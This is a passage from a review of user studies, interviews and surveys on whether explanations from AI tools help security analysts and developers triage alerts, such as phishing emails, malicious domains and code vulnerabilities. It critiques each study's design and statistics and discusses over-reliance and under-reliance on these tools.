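Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*. They asked 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge to use an AI's help to decide which internet domains to block as malicious. Attackers use malicious domains to host fake login pages or send commands to malware, but blocking a harmless domain can cut employees off from a service they need. The researchers compared participants who saw explanations of the AI's decisions with those who did not.

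The explanations lowered participants' trust in the AI and did not improve their performance. Participants did not find the task more demanding with explanations, so extra mental effort probably does not explain the lack of improvement.

Roch and colleagues concluded from participants' comments that people who know the field apply their own criteria, and that seeing where the AI draws the line can create ambiguity and mistrust. For example, an analyst might judge a domain by who registered it and when, then learn that the AI relied on the number of digits in its name. The digits may be a useful statistical signal, but the analyst can't tell whether they justify this decision. Even if the prediction were correct, the reason for it would look bad to an expert, contrary to the premise that good reasons go with correct predictions.

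Lower trust is a failure only if the AI deserved more. If participants without explanations trusted it too much, the drop was an improvement.

If the explanations had mainly led participants to reject wrong predictions, their performance should have improved, but it didn't. They may have become more critical of the AI without changing many decisions, as the paper's title suggests. Or they may have rejected more predictions, both right and wrong, so that the gains and losses cancelled out. Separate rejection rates for right and wrong predictions would distinguish between these possibilities, but a drop in trust ratings can't. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with tweets, faithful highlights also lowered stated trust, yet people with the best classifier followed its mistakes more often.

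The experiment tested together the premises that practitioners can tell good reasons from bad ones and that they rely on the AI accordingly. It had a large sample for security research but could still have missed a modest benefit. With two equal groups, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it would probably have missed a 3-point gain like the one in the used-car experiment.

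### False reasons for wrong verdicts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports separate results for right and wrong verdicts. Microsoft tested its own product, an AI agent that sorts emails that employees report as possible phishing. Each of 167 professional security analysts classified 25 emails as malicious or not. They earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, and Microsoft paid more to analysts who were both fast and accurate.

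One group worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order. For two other groups, the emails that the agent considered malicious came first. One of these groups also saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file containing its reasons, while the other saw no verdicts or reasons.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails collected for the trial, so Bono created some by reversing its verdicts and attaching plausible but false reasons. For a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365, he used the agent's reasons for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst saw 25 emails, of which one was malicious but cleared, one was harmless but flagged, and 23 had correct verdicts.

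| Email | Analyst's decision | With verdicts and reasons | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, rightly flagged | Flagged it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, rightly cleared | Cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Flagged it | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Cleared it | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows severe over-reliance. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack as those who didn't. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the 95% confidence interval for the 29-point difference (about 12 to 46 points) excludes zero.

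Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts, because the difference in the third row was not significant. But the confidence interval for that 6-point difference runs from about −13 to 25 points, so the agent could still have caused many more false alarms on the emails it wrongly flagged.

Analysts with the agent still made better decisions overall. Their accuracy across all 25 emails, calculated from the rates in the table, was about 83%, compared with 68% for analysts without it. Both groups missed about 0.9 of the five malicious emails on average, but analysts with the agent wrongly flagged about three harmless emails, while those without it flagged about seven. The agent alone was right 92% of the time, so, as in many of the everyday experiments, people did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone.

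Following the agent was also a sensible strategy. The researchers had told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Analysts earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so flagging an email made sense only if its chance of being malicious was above 20%. An analyst who had found nothing suspicious in an email the agent cleared therefore had good reason to accept the verdict. Whenever the agent was wrong, accepting its verdict was over-reliance by the usual definition, but it would be appropriate by Fok and Weld's standard.

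It isn't possible to tell from the trial how much the false reasons contributed, because they always accompanied a wrong verdict. The verdict appeared on the main screen, while the reasons were in a separate file that analysts could ignore. The order of the emails also differed between the two groups in the table. Analysts with the agent saw the wrongly cleared email late, among 19 harmless ones, when they may have been tired or expecting another harmless email. Comparing them with the third group would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts and reasons, but Bono makes this comparison only for productivity. Depending on the scenario, seeing the verdicts and reasons accounted for 13% to 22% of the gain in attacks found per minute. The rest came from having analysts review only the emails the agent had flagged.

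Bono recommends this arrangement, in which nobody reads the emails that the agent clears, because analysts usually agree with those verdicts. But in the trial, analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared. They spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email (the paper labels the figure as seconds, but the totals add up only in minutes). At that speed, reading 20 cleared emails takes 36 minutes, so catching one attack takes about 67 minutes. That would be worthwhile if a missed attack cost the company much more than an hour's work. If the agent made fewer mistakes than in the trial, catching an attack would take longer.

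### Evidence without a verdict

A tool can also show evidence without giving a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for people who investigate network intrusion alerts. It learns which kinds of information earlier investigators found useful, such as packet counts or traffic content, and suggests where to look for each new alert. It uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack.

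In an experiment with 13 people who were not security analysts, a version of the assistant that made all its suggestions at the start improved classification accuracy by 21.1% and reduced the time per alert by 24%. Results were mixed for a version that exchanged suggestions with the user over several rounds.

This experiment tests whether explanations make checking easier, because participants had no verdict to accept or reject. The result is encouraging but comes from a very small group of beginners, who probably had more to gain from advice on where to look than experienced analysts would. The researchers lacked suitable records from real analysts, so they trained the assistant on the choices of simulated ones. Whether it can learn useful habits from professionals is still untested.

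### Comparing styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation in a simulated alert-triage task. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each classified 16 alerts, four with each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

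| | Confidence display | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Confidence with optional reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The explanation style affected people's decisions as well as their ratings. Counterfactuals led to more correct decisions than written reasons alone, as in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, but they also required the most effort. A confidence display with optional reasons did about as well with a lower workload.

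Every participant saw explanations throughout, so these results can't show that any of the styles was better than no explanation. Rajhans does not report how often the AI was right, so some styles may have raised accuracy only by making people agree with the AI more often, as in the used-car experiment. The last row of the table counts any change of mind, including a change from a right answer to a wrong one, although Rajhans calls these reversals "justified".

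The trust row has a similar problem, because Rajhans calls it "trust calibration" but it comes from a questionnaire that measures only how much people trust the AI. The experiment therefore supports the premise that explanations influence decisions, but not the stronger claim that they make people rely on right predictions and reject wrong ones. It is also weak evidence about longer investigations, since it had only 96 decisions per style and each took about 20 seconds.

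*Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) compared handwritten explanations in phishing warnings with ones written by two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment measured how often 750 people clicked through the warnings, which is a real decision rather than a rating. Well-constructed explanations from the language models protected people at least as well as the handwritten ones. This result is useful for a company that can't write every warning by hand, but it is more about how to produce explanations than how much they help a professional judge an uncertain alert.

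By contrast, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) studied opinions in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveying 248 people who work in security operations centres (SOCs) and interviewing 24 analysts. Participants were willing to accept output from a less accurate AI if its explanation seemed relevant and had evidence behind it. Rastogi and colleagues argue that explanations suited to each analyst's role can make triage more efficient, but a survey and interviews can't show whether such explanations would improve analysts' decisions.

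The willingness to trade accuracy for explanations could be harmful. If a team chooses a tool that is right 80% of the time and explains its predictions over one that is right 90% of the time and does not, it gets 20 mistakes per 100 predictions instead of 10. The explanations would have to help the team catch half of those 20 mistakes, without causing it to reject any correct predictions, just to match accepting everything from the more accurate tool.

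### What a trust rating leaves unknown

*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (Lin, 2025) describes AdaTaint, which uses a language model to help a static analyser recognise dangerous data flows, then filters out probable false alarms. In a small experiment, twelve professional developers triaged alerts from the ordinary analyser and from AdaTaint. With AdaTaint, their average trust rating rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5, and the time per alert fell from 42 to 29 seconds.

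The higher rating may well have been deserved, since AdaTaint's precision on benchmark programs was 84%, compared with 62% for the ordinary analyser. Jacovi and colleagues test for warranted trust by checking whether trust rises because the tool has improved. But Lin does not report whether the developers' decisions were correct, so the rating could be consistent with very different behaviour.

Suppose two developers each receive 100 alerts from AdaTaint, 84 of them real. One accepts all 100 and so acts on 16 false alarms. The other checks them and dismisses only the 16 false ones. Both could rate their trust at 4.1, so the rating doesn't distinguish between them. The shorter triage time is also ambiguous, because the developers may have recognised real flaws faster or checked less.

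The developers also never saw the alerts that the filter removed, so they couldn't take those alerts into account when rating the tool. AdaTaint found 76.2% of the flaws in the benchmarks without the filter and 75.4% with it, so the filter hid about one in every 100 real flaws that the rest of the system had found. That may be a good exchange for far fewer false alarms. The experiment tests none of the four premises about explanations, because it changed which alerts developers saw and how accurate they were.

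In *Explaining trust and acceptance of AI in digital security*, Haesen (2025) asked 52 people aged 18 to 66 about an imaginary phishing tool, with or without an explanation. People who trusted the tool more were more willing to use it, and the explanation did not strengthen this relationship. Participants did not classify any emails, so the survey cannot show whether they would have relied on the tool appropriately.

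Trust can also change during a session. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people triaging a series of alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI that sometimes gave misleading recommendations. Some participants gradually accepted more recommendations and spent less time on each. Others became sceptical after an early mistake and kept overriding the AI even when its later recommendations were correct. Participants were also more likely to accept a recommendation worded assertively than one worded cautiously.

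The experiment does not establish that early mistakes have such lasting effects. All participants saw the same alerts and AI behaviour in the same order, so they all encountered the AI's mistakes at the same points. Those who remained sceptical may have been more sceptical to begin with. Malamas and Koutras also describe the participants without stating how many there were. A stronger test would randomly assign some people to see the mistakes early and others late. If early mistakes do have lasting effects, a tool's first week could determine how people use it for months.

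### Explaining vulnerabilities in code

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the two experiments that come closest to the situation of a developer with an alert about code. In the first, 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots of findings from a static analyser and decided whether each reported vulnerability was real. They saw some findings with explanations written by GPT-4 and others in Qodana, a commercial tool without these explanations. Half started with the GPT-4 explanations and half with Qodana.

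| | Correct with GPT-4's explanations | Correct with Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Started with GPT-4's explanations | 52% | 56% |
| Started with Qodana | 30% | 24% |

On average, participants judged 41% of findings correctly with the explanations and 40% without them. Yet they rated the explanations 4.24 out of 6, compared with 3.45 for Qodana, and 13 of the 20 preferred them. The large gap between the two groups of participants makes a modest effect on decisions hard to detect, so the explanations may still have helped.

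The lack of improvement may be partly because GPT-4 sometimes explained false positives as if they were real vulnerabilities. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency in a later version of the tool. If the tool's explanations are equally convincing for real and false alerts, a convincing explanation is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

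For the second experiment, Johnson and colleagues redesigned the tool. An AI agent now has to read the project's code and the analyser's rule before it explains an alert, and it links each explanation to the path the data takes through the program. The agent is not allowed to look for new vulnerabilities or change the code. Twenty-four participants used both the old and new versions on the same findings.

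The odds of proposing a correct repair were 2.6 times as high with the new version. If half of the repairs had been correct with the old version, the new one would raise the share to about 72%. Participants also found the new version easier to use. But they were no better or faster at triage (deciding which findings were real), and their trust did not change. Johnson and colleagues treat the triage result as uninformative and do not claim that the two versions are equally good.

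In interviews afterwards, participants said they based their trust on their own reading of the code and valued the links for taking them to the right place quickly. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. It may also explain why trust stayed the same, since people who check the code themselves have less need to trust the tool. The new version differed from the old one in several ways, though, so the links may not have caused the better repairs. Both versions included written explanations, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without any.

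No published experiment on vulnerability detection appears to have deliberately varied whether the explanation was correct. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment in which master's students looked for flaws such as buffer overflows in six pieces of code, with or without highlights. Explainability methods produced the highlights, and none were deliberately made wrong. The paper uses 263 of the students' comments to test how well language models analyse such text.

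A direct test would show developers both real alerts and false alarms, and vary the explanation separately from the alert. For the customer lookup, some developers would read that the pasted name on line 3 can alter the database command, some would read an incorrect claim about the log message on line 4, and the rest would see no explanation. If developers dismissed the alert more often after reading the incorrect claim, the bad explanation would have caused them to reject a correct prediction. False alarms with convincing explanations would test whether developers also accept incorrect predictions.

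Such an experiment would need far more decisions than most of these studies collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of real alerts that developers accept, researchers would need about 290 decisions for each kind of explanation. If each developer reviewed ten real alerts, the experiment would need at least 29 developers for each kind, and more if some developers accept alerts more readily than others.

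## What practitioners say they need

Practitioners may want something other than the explanations researchers choose to test in experiments, and they can refuse to use a tool that doesn't provide it. Most of the evidence on what they want comes from interviews and surveys of people who monitor networks for attacks. Few of these studies involve developers who repair code.

### False alarms, rules and adoption

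Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. They were seven managers, three researchers, three security engineers, two analysts, two developers and a penetration tester, who breaks into systems to find their weaknesses. All had spent at least a year designing, managing or using tools that classify security events.

Participants' main complaint about machine learning was false alarms. One manager said that customers annoyed by them would replace the tool. Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks. They expected every tool to miss some, and ran several side by side so that one might catch what another missed.

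Mink and colleagues concluded that wrong classifications were still a key obstacle to adoption, which researchers had usually blamed on the lack of explanations. Ten participants named effectiveness as a factor in choosing a tool and ten named usability, which includes understanding its output, so these counts don't show which matters more. One developer said that people avoid statistical tools because nobody can explain their errors. The argument for putting false alarms first is that participants said they or their customers would stop using a tool because of them. Explanations would not remove this problem, since 495 of the imaginary scanner's 585 alerts would still be false even if it explained every one.

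Participants generally found rules easier to understand than learned models. An engineer said they could trace an alert back to the rule that caused it. But a manager said that when somebody else wrote the rule, analysts go looking for its author to ask what it means. A researcher checked complex rules the same way as learned models, by running them on historical data and counting the false alarms. A team that replaces a classifier with hundreds of inherited rules may therefore gain less clarity than it expects.

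### Checking the model and understanding the event

Mink and colleagues then described four kinds of explanation, adapted to each participant's work, and asked whether they would help. The last two columns show how many participants mentioned each purpose.

| Explanation | Example for a suspicious file | Would help | To check the model | To understand the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | It contacts servers that attackers are known to use | 15 | 7 | 5 (with history) |
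| Confidence score | "Malicious" with 90% confidence | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Similar examples | It resembles three known malware files | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Highlighted history | It appeared in earlier attacks | 16 | 2 | 5 (with features) |

Nearly all the practitioners liked every kind of explanation, but for different purposes. An explanation can help them check whether the model is right, or it can help them understand the attack and decide what to do next. In the customer lookup example, highlighting the pasted name helps a practitioner check the model. To understand the attack and respond to it, the practitioner needs other facts, such as whether the public search box reaches the function and which customer records an attacker could read. Mink and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on explanations for checking the model and neglected those for understanding the attack.

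Participants used confidence scores only for the first purpose. A manager suggested investigating by hand any alert that scored below 70%. Under the assumptions of the earlier one-hour example, checking was the best choice up to a 90% chance that the alert was real, so a 70% cutoff would leave many alerts unchecked that should be checked. The policy also needs calibrated scores. A researcher disliked such scores for high-stakes decisions and said, "you don't want to be 72% confident."

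Similar examples served both purposes. One engineer imagined a tool flagging a network packet identical to one it had let through two weeks earlier. The engineer would investigate both, because the model might have changed or an earlier attack might have succeeded unnoticed. Others wanted limits on which examples a tool retrieves. A manager asked for attacks from the past 90 to 120 days because they would be more likely to belong to current campaigns. A developer had found that examples from outside an organisation's network confused people.

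Some participants also worried about explanations. One engineer feared that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst that a real attack was a false positive. Over-reliance in the Microsoft phishing trial later gave this fear some support, although the trial could not separate the effect of the false reasons from the effect of the wrong verdict. One analyst proposed that tools warn users about possible errors and show any evidence that conflicts with the verdict.

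A manager said he knew nobody who reacts to an alert without investigating it first. If so, a wrong explanation for a false alarm mostly wastes time. An explanation that makes a real alert look harmless is more dangerous, because the analyst may then close the alert without investigating.

One manager wanted tools to recommend actions, such as blocking particular network addresses, but considered this riskier than giving a general explanation. A wrong recommendation could make an incident worse. Another suggestion was to show how colleagues had ranked similar alerts. This could save time, but if the first few analysts dismissed a real attack, others might repeat their mistake.

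Mink and colleagues do not claim that their 18 participants represent the profession. Participants could mention whatever came to mind, so a low count in the table doesn't mean the others disagreed.

### Short answers with local context

In a later study, Rastogi and colleagues interviewed 24 analysts, who also asked for context. When told that a tool was 92% confident in a phishing alert, they wanted to know which logs or past incidents the number was based on. They wanted tools to connect related alerts, such as a phishing email and a later attempt by the same account to gain administrator rights.

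Rastogi and colleagues report that analysts doing triage looked first for a short summary, known signs of an attack and the next step to take. The analysts rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions, such as those LIME and SHAP produce, or fields showing the model's uncertainty. Senior analysts investigating a complicated attack wanted more technical detail, while some experienced staff thought step-by-step guidance was useful only to beginners. The researchers therefore recommend a short default view that analysts can expand.

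One analyst said inaccurate explanations were tolerable because extra information that was right 60% of the time would save time in about 60% of cases, and analysts would learn from experience which cases those were. Such learning is doubtful, since an analyst who closes a real alert may never find out that it was real.

Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. They made it by sorting interview remarks into levels of trust and complexity. The curve is a reasonable summary of what analysts said, but the researchers did not measure trust at different lengths of explanation, and the length that produces the most trust may not produce the best decisions.

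### Missed attacks and over-reliance

Language models have changed what practitioners worry about. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, all of whom had used language models. The participants listed possible uses for the models, drew a workflow that included one, argued against their own design, and rated five risks by how serious the consequences would be.

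Participants in almost every interview rated over-reliance highest, mainly because they feared that an analyst would accept a model's wrong verdict and let an attack through. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said the head of security at a large company.

A manager said this could happen gradually. People use a model every day and it works, so they skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions nobody assigned to it. Others blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision. A few admitted they did not always verify a model's output.

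Most participants preferred to keep a person in charge of important decisions. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought models help junior staff most. If both are right, the people who use the models most are the least able to catch their mistakes, so keeping a person in charge may not be much protection.

A majority wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That makes sense when a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted investigation. But it also recreates the problem that Mink and colleagues' participants complained about, because more false alarms leave less time for each alert. Participants gave time pressure as one reason for accepting a model's answer unchecked.

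Participants disagreed about the value of explanations. Many wanted reasons and sources so that they could verify a verdict. But an analyst warned that cited sources are not always reliable, and an engineer pointed out that a model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Others thought the model's main weakness was that it lacked information about their organisation. In one case it kept flagging large encrypted transfers at night as possible theft, when they were the company's scheduled backups. The analyst needed the backup schedule, since a list of influential features would only have confirmed that the transfers looked suspicious.

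Practitioners often recommended safeguards they had not installed. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, but only one reported using it. Several said competition left them little choice but to adopt language models.

The shift from false alarms to missed attacks is plausible, but these two studies can't measure it because they covered different people and different tools. Mink and colleagues recruited nobody from the European Economic Area, while most of Thurner and colleagues' participants worked in Western Europe. Thurner and colleagues also included over-reliance in their list of risks and defined it as "excessive dependence", which invites a high rating. A rating of how serious a risk would be doesn't show how often analysts over-rely on a tool.

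### Tools that analysts leave unused

Under-reliance persists. In *We Really Need the Help of AI*, Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025) studied the cybersecurity department of a large international financial organisation, where security analysts made little use of the AI tools its data scientists had built for them. They interviewed six analysts, six data scientists and three leaders, and found barriers that included distrust of the tools' output, models that were hard to interpret, worries about losing jobs and poor channels for feedback.

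Unlike Mink and colleagues, Slavova and Zhauniarovich find that weak explanations are among the main barriers. They recommend simpler explanations suited to analysts' work, along with career mentoring and closer cooperation between analysts and data scientists. Simpler explanations alone would probably not persuade someone who expects the tool to replace them.

Ignoring a tool is appropriate if its alerts are usually wrong and take a long time to check. The study, though, treats low use as a problem to overcome and uses a theoretical framework about why people resist innovations. To tell resistance from good judgement, the organisation would need to compare the tools' past alerts with what investigators eventually found. The evidence of low use is also informal, since it began with a short poll in the department.

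### The work of judging explanations

Explanations can take up the time that a tool was supposed to save. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, interviewed 12 threat analysts, detection engineers and heads of security. They describe attention shifting from the original signals to the AI's account of them, including its confidence scores, highlighted features and records of where the evidence came from. They call the extra work of reading and verifying all this "explanation load".

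If an explanation shortens a one-hour check to 50 minutes but takes 15 minutes to read and verify, each alert takes 65 minutes. Over 585 alerts, the explanations would add about 49 hours of work.

A survey of 856 security professionals by the training organisation ISC2 also found that AI shifts effort towards verifying output, according to *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* (Sivesind, 2026). However, Roch and colleagues' participants did not rate blocking malicious domains as more demanding when they had explanations, so the load probably depends on the task and on how much there is to read.

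Singh and Mulgund also found that trust moves in cycles of deference and scepticism. According to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, confidence rises after visible successes and falls after errors. This could calibrate trust if visible outcomes were a fair sample, but a false alarm that shuts down a service is much easier to notice than an undetected attack. The university's account reports 32 interviews instead of 12 and is labelled as written by an AI and edited by a staff member, so its details deserve some caution.

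Analysts in this research asked both whether a decision was correct and whether they could defend it later. Regulators, lawyers or auditors might examine it, and some organisations require a second approval or a written record when somebody overrides the AI. Analysts can therefore also file an explanation as a justification for their decision, a use that the argument for explanations does not cover.

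Having to justify decisions can improve them if it makes analysts look for evidence, but it can also encourage over-reliance on the tool. Suppose accepting a verdict takes one click, while overriding it takes a half-hour report and a colleague's signature. An analyst with moderate doubts has a good personal reason to accept the verdict, especially if it comes with a fluent explanation that an auditor would find convincing. Requiring a short written reason for both choices would reduce the difference in effort.

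### How 9% became a measure of trust

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but a headline can change what they measured. In June 2026, Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reported on a survey by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. The same 20-point fall appeared in several forms:

| Where | What fell from 29% to 9% |
|---|---|
| Muncaster's headline | Trust in automated AI scanning |
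| Muncaster's article | Organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing |
| OODA Loop | In 2025, professionals who thought autonomous AI could meet their testing needs; in 2026, organisations willing to rely on it |
| Cobalt's summary | Full automation "as a preferred approach" (a 20-point drop) |

These wordings describe an attitude, a practice, a belief and a preference. Preference is the most likely reading because it appears in the summary of Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), which comes from the company that ran the survey. Neither that summary nor the news reports, including OODA Loop's *AI Decline?*, quote the survey question. Muncaster also reports that 47% preferred a hybrid of people and AI and that 47% used automation for low-risk systems. With the 9%, these add up to 103%, so the three figures can't all come from one question that allowed only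 one answer.

Someone can trust a tool and still not want to rely on it alone. A developer might accept nearly all of a scanner's alerts about SQL injection but hire a person to check whether one customer can see another's invoices. That developer would count among the 91%. More people can also use AI tools while fewer rely on them alone. The SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 people in the field and reported that security teams adopted AI faster in 2026 than in any earlier year.

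The 20-point fall is too large to be sampling error. If about 450 comparable people answered the same question each year, the margin of error on the change would be about 5 points. Changes in the question or in who answered could still explain part of the fall.

Seventy-eight percent of respondents had seen automated tools miss vulnerabilities, which is a reason for caution. But one miss in a year is enough to answer yes, so the figure doesn't measure how often the tools fail or whether human testers miss less.

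Cobalt benefits if the market wants both, because it sells testing by people and has launched its own autonomous test. By contrast, in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 96% of respondents said that defensive AI, which Darktrace sells, significantly improves their security. Each company chose what to ask and which answers to publicise, though its commercial interest doesn't make its figures false.

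Survey results also depend on who answers. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of security leaders believed that their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, compared with 15% of practitioners. Only 8% of respondents to Darktrace's survey were operators, analysts or incident responders, according to *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026 Methodology* (2026). A survey made up mostly of managers may provide little evidence about the people who handle the alerts.

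### From preferences to decisions

Practitioners can reliably report which facts they have to look up for every alert, when they stop reading, and what made them abandon a tool. So when analysts in separate studies ask for local context, tool developers have good reason to believe it is missing.

Practitioners are much less reliable when they report their own errors. Suppose an analyst closes 1,000 alerts on a tool's advice, and 20 of them are real attacks, but only one is ever discovered. The analyst would think the advice was wrong 0.1% of the time, when the true figure is 2%, and could honestly recommend the tool to a colleague. With the figures from the one-hour example, closing alerts without checking them would be sensible at an error rate of 0.1% but a serious mistake at 2%.

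People can also prefer explanations that don't help them. In Johnson and colleagues' first experiment, most participants preferred GPT-4's explanations but judged findings hardly any better with them. Disliking an explanation doesn't show that it is unhelpful either, because one that exposes a tool's weaknesses may be unpleasant to read but still prevent a mistake.

The requests in these interviews are therefore best treated as proposals to test. Researchers could show analysts alerts about night-time transfers, give some the backup schedule and others a list of influential features, and count how many real and false alerts each group closes. Thurner and colleagues suggest a related experiment in which junior and senior analysts would work under time pressure while researchers vary the model's reasons, sources and confidence scores.

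Researchers can check what people say about their habits against records of use. Thurner and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one SOC sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding something and rarely asked the model to make a high-stakes decision. This fits the interviewees' stated wish to make such decisions themselves, but an analyst who asks what a suspicious command does may still close the alert because of the answer. To find out, researchers have to follow the work through to the decision, as they can when they watch developers use a detector on their own code.

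## What happens when the tools are used on real work

Steenhoek and colleagues recruited 17 professional developers at Microsoft to run DeepVulGuard on projects they worked on. The developers had a median of 11 years' experience, and more than half had expertise in building static analysis tools. Each used the detector for about 28 minutes while thinking aloud. Together they scanned 1.7 million lines of code, and the detector raised 170 alerts.

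Participants gave direct feedback on 51 alerts from the full version of the tool and considered 18% of them (about nine) useful. The rest were false alarms, either because the tool lacked context (51% of all alerts) or because it mistook a harmless pattern for a flaw (31%), such as a fixed piece of text for a password. With so few alerts, the useful share on similar code could plausibly be from 10% to 30%.

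This is far below the tool's 80% precision on a benchmark. The benchmark consists of Python code, while most participants worked in C# or TypeScript, which made up 6% of the training data. The benchmark examples also fit inside one function, so they leave out the surrounding program. A lower base rate probably contributed too.

### A redirect that looked dangerous

One false alarm concerned a C# function that sends the user's browser to an address stored in a field called `PageURL`. If outsiders can set that address, an attacker can send people a link that starts at a trusted website and ends at a fake login page. DeepVulGuard predicted that outsiders could set it. The developer dismissed the alert, knowing that the address came from a database the company controlled.

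The alert included a sensible reason for a wrong prediction. The fact that proved it wrong was outside the function, so highlighting different tokens would not have helped.

An explanation could still have made the check quicker by stating the assumption behind the alert: "This is a flaw only if somebody outside the company can change `PageURL`." The developer in the study could have said at once whether that was true. A new colleague would have to find out who can write to the database, but would at least know what to look for. If the company later lets customers edit their own pages, the answer changes and the same alert becomes correct.

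Steenhoek and colleagues relied on the developers to judge each alert. This was reasonable because the developers knew their own systems, but some of the alerts they dismissed may have been real. One developer rejected a warning about a file containing an access key while conceding that "it is a vulnerability", reasoning that anyone who could read that file could already read all kinds of password files. The 18% therefore measures how often developers found an alert worth having, which is not quite the same as precision.

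### Scores, highlights and long explanations

The researchers sorted the developers' comments on each feature. The percentages are shares of comments, so developers who commented more count for more.

| Feature | Favourable comments | Most common complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 50% | Unclear what it meant (39%) |
| Written explanation | 35% | Too long (42%) |
| Highlighted code | 21% | Seemed incomplete (58%) |

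Developers mostly used the confidence score to decide which alerts to read first. This puts the most likely flaws at the top, but many developers wanted to see the most important ones first. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest combining confidence with severity. In 11% of the comments, developers said a high-confidence false alarm had damaged their trust in the tool.

One developer usually read only a line or two of an explanation and preferred to look at the proposed repair, because the changed code made the problem clear. Some explanations contradicted the repair that came with them. In one case, the repair used an insecure function that the explanation warned against.

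The tool highlighted only the tokens its model had selected, which could begin in the middle of a word, so the highlights seemed incomplete. One developer wondered whether the tool had marked the wrong line. The model may have worked as intended, but highlighting exactly what it had selected made the tool look broken. Other developers wanted the tool to highlight the place where they would fix the code, which was often much earlier in the program.

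Among the developers, 53% said they trusted the tool's warnings, and about 30% said they had lost trust in the tool because of frequent false alarms. The question about trust did not separate trusting an alert enough to read the code from trusting it enough to change the code, so the 53% figure does not show that developers trusted the tool too much, even though few alerts were useful. In the earlier example with a one-hour check, an alert with an 18% chance of being real justifies only a check.

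All the developers had the explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations improved their decisions. It is much better evidence about why alerts fail, because the people judging them knew the context that benchmarks leave out.

### An explanation that analysts seldom opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, describes how researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States added a new explanation tool to a malware classifier that a security team already used. The tool used a version of SHAP to list the ten features that had most influenced each prediction. The researchers recorded clicks for 36 days before they introduced the tool, when the team had an older explanation display, and for 43 days afterwards.

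The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the team promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. Analysts opened the old explanation for two of the nine promoted alerts in the first period, and the new one for two of the eight in the second. The researchers also sent all 11 analysts a questionnaire about trust, and one completed it.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not make analysts' decisions more accurate, but their data can't show whether they did. The study recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, which they did in 15 of the 16 cases where it gave a definite verdict, but analysts can agree with a classifier that is wrong. They also opened only four explanations, too few to reveal any but a very large effect.

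The low use is more informative, although it had practical causes too. The new display was in a separate program from the analysts' main dashboard, and some analysts had missed the training session. But the researchers also found that checking how the classifier produced its results was not part of the job. Analysts had several detectors, which often disagreed, and they could examine the suspicious file itself, so working out how one detector had produced its result was a slow way to decide about the file.

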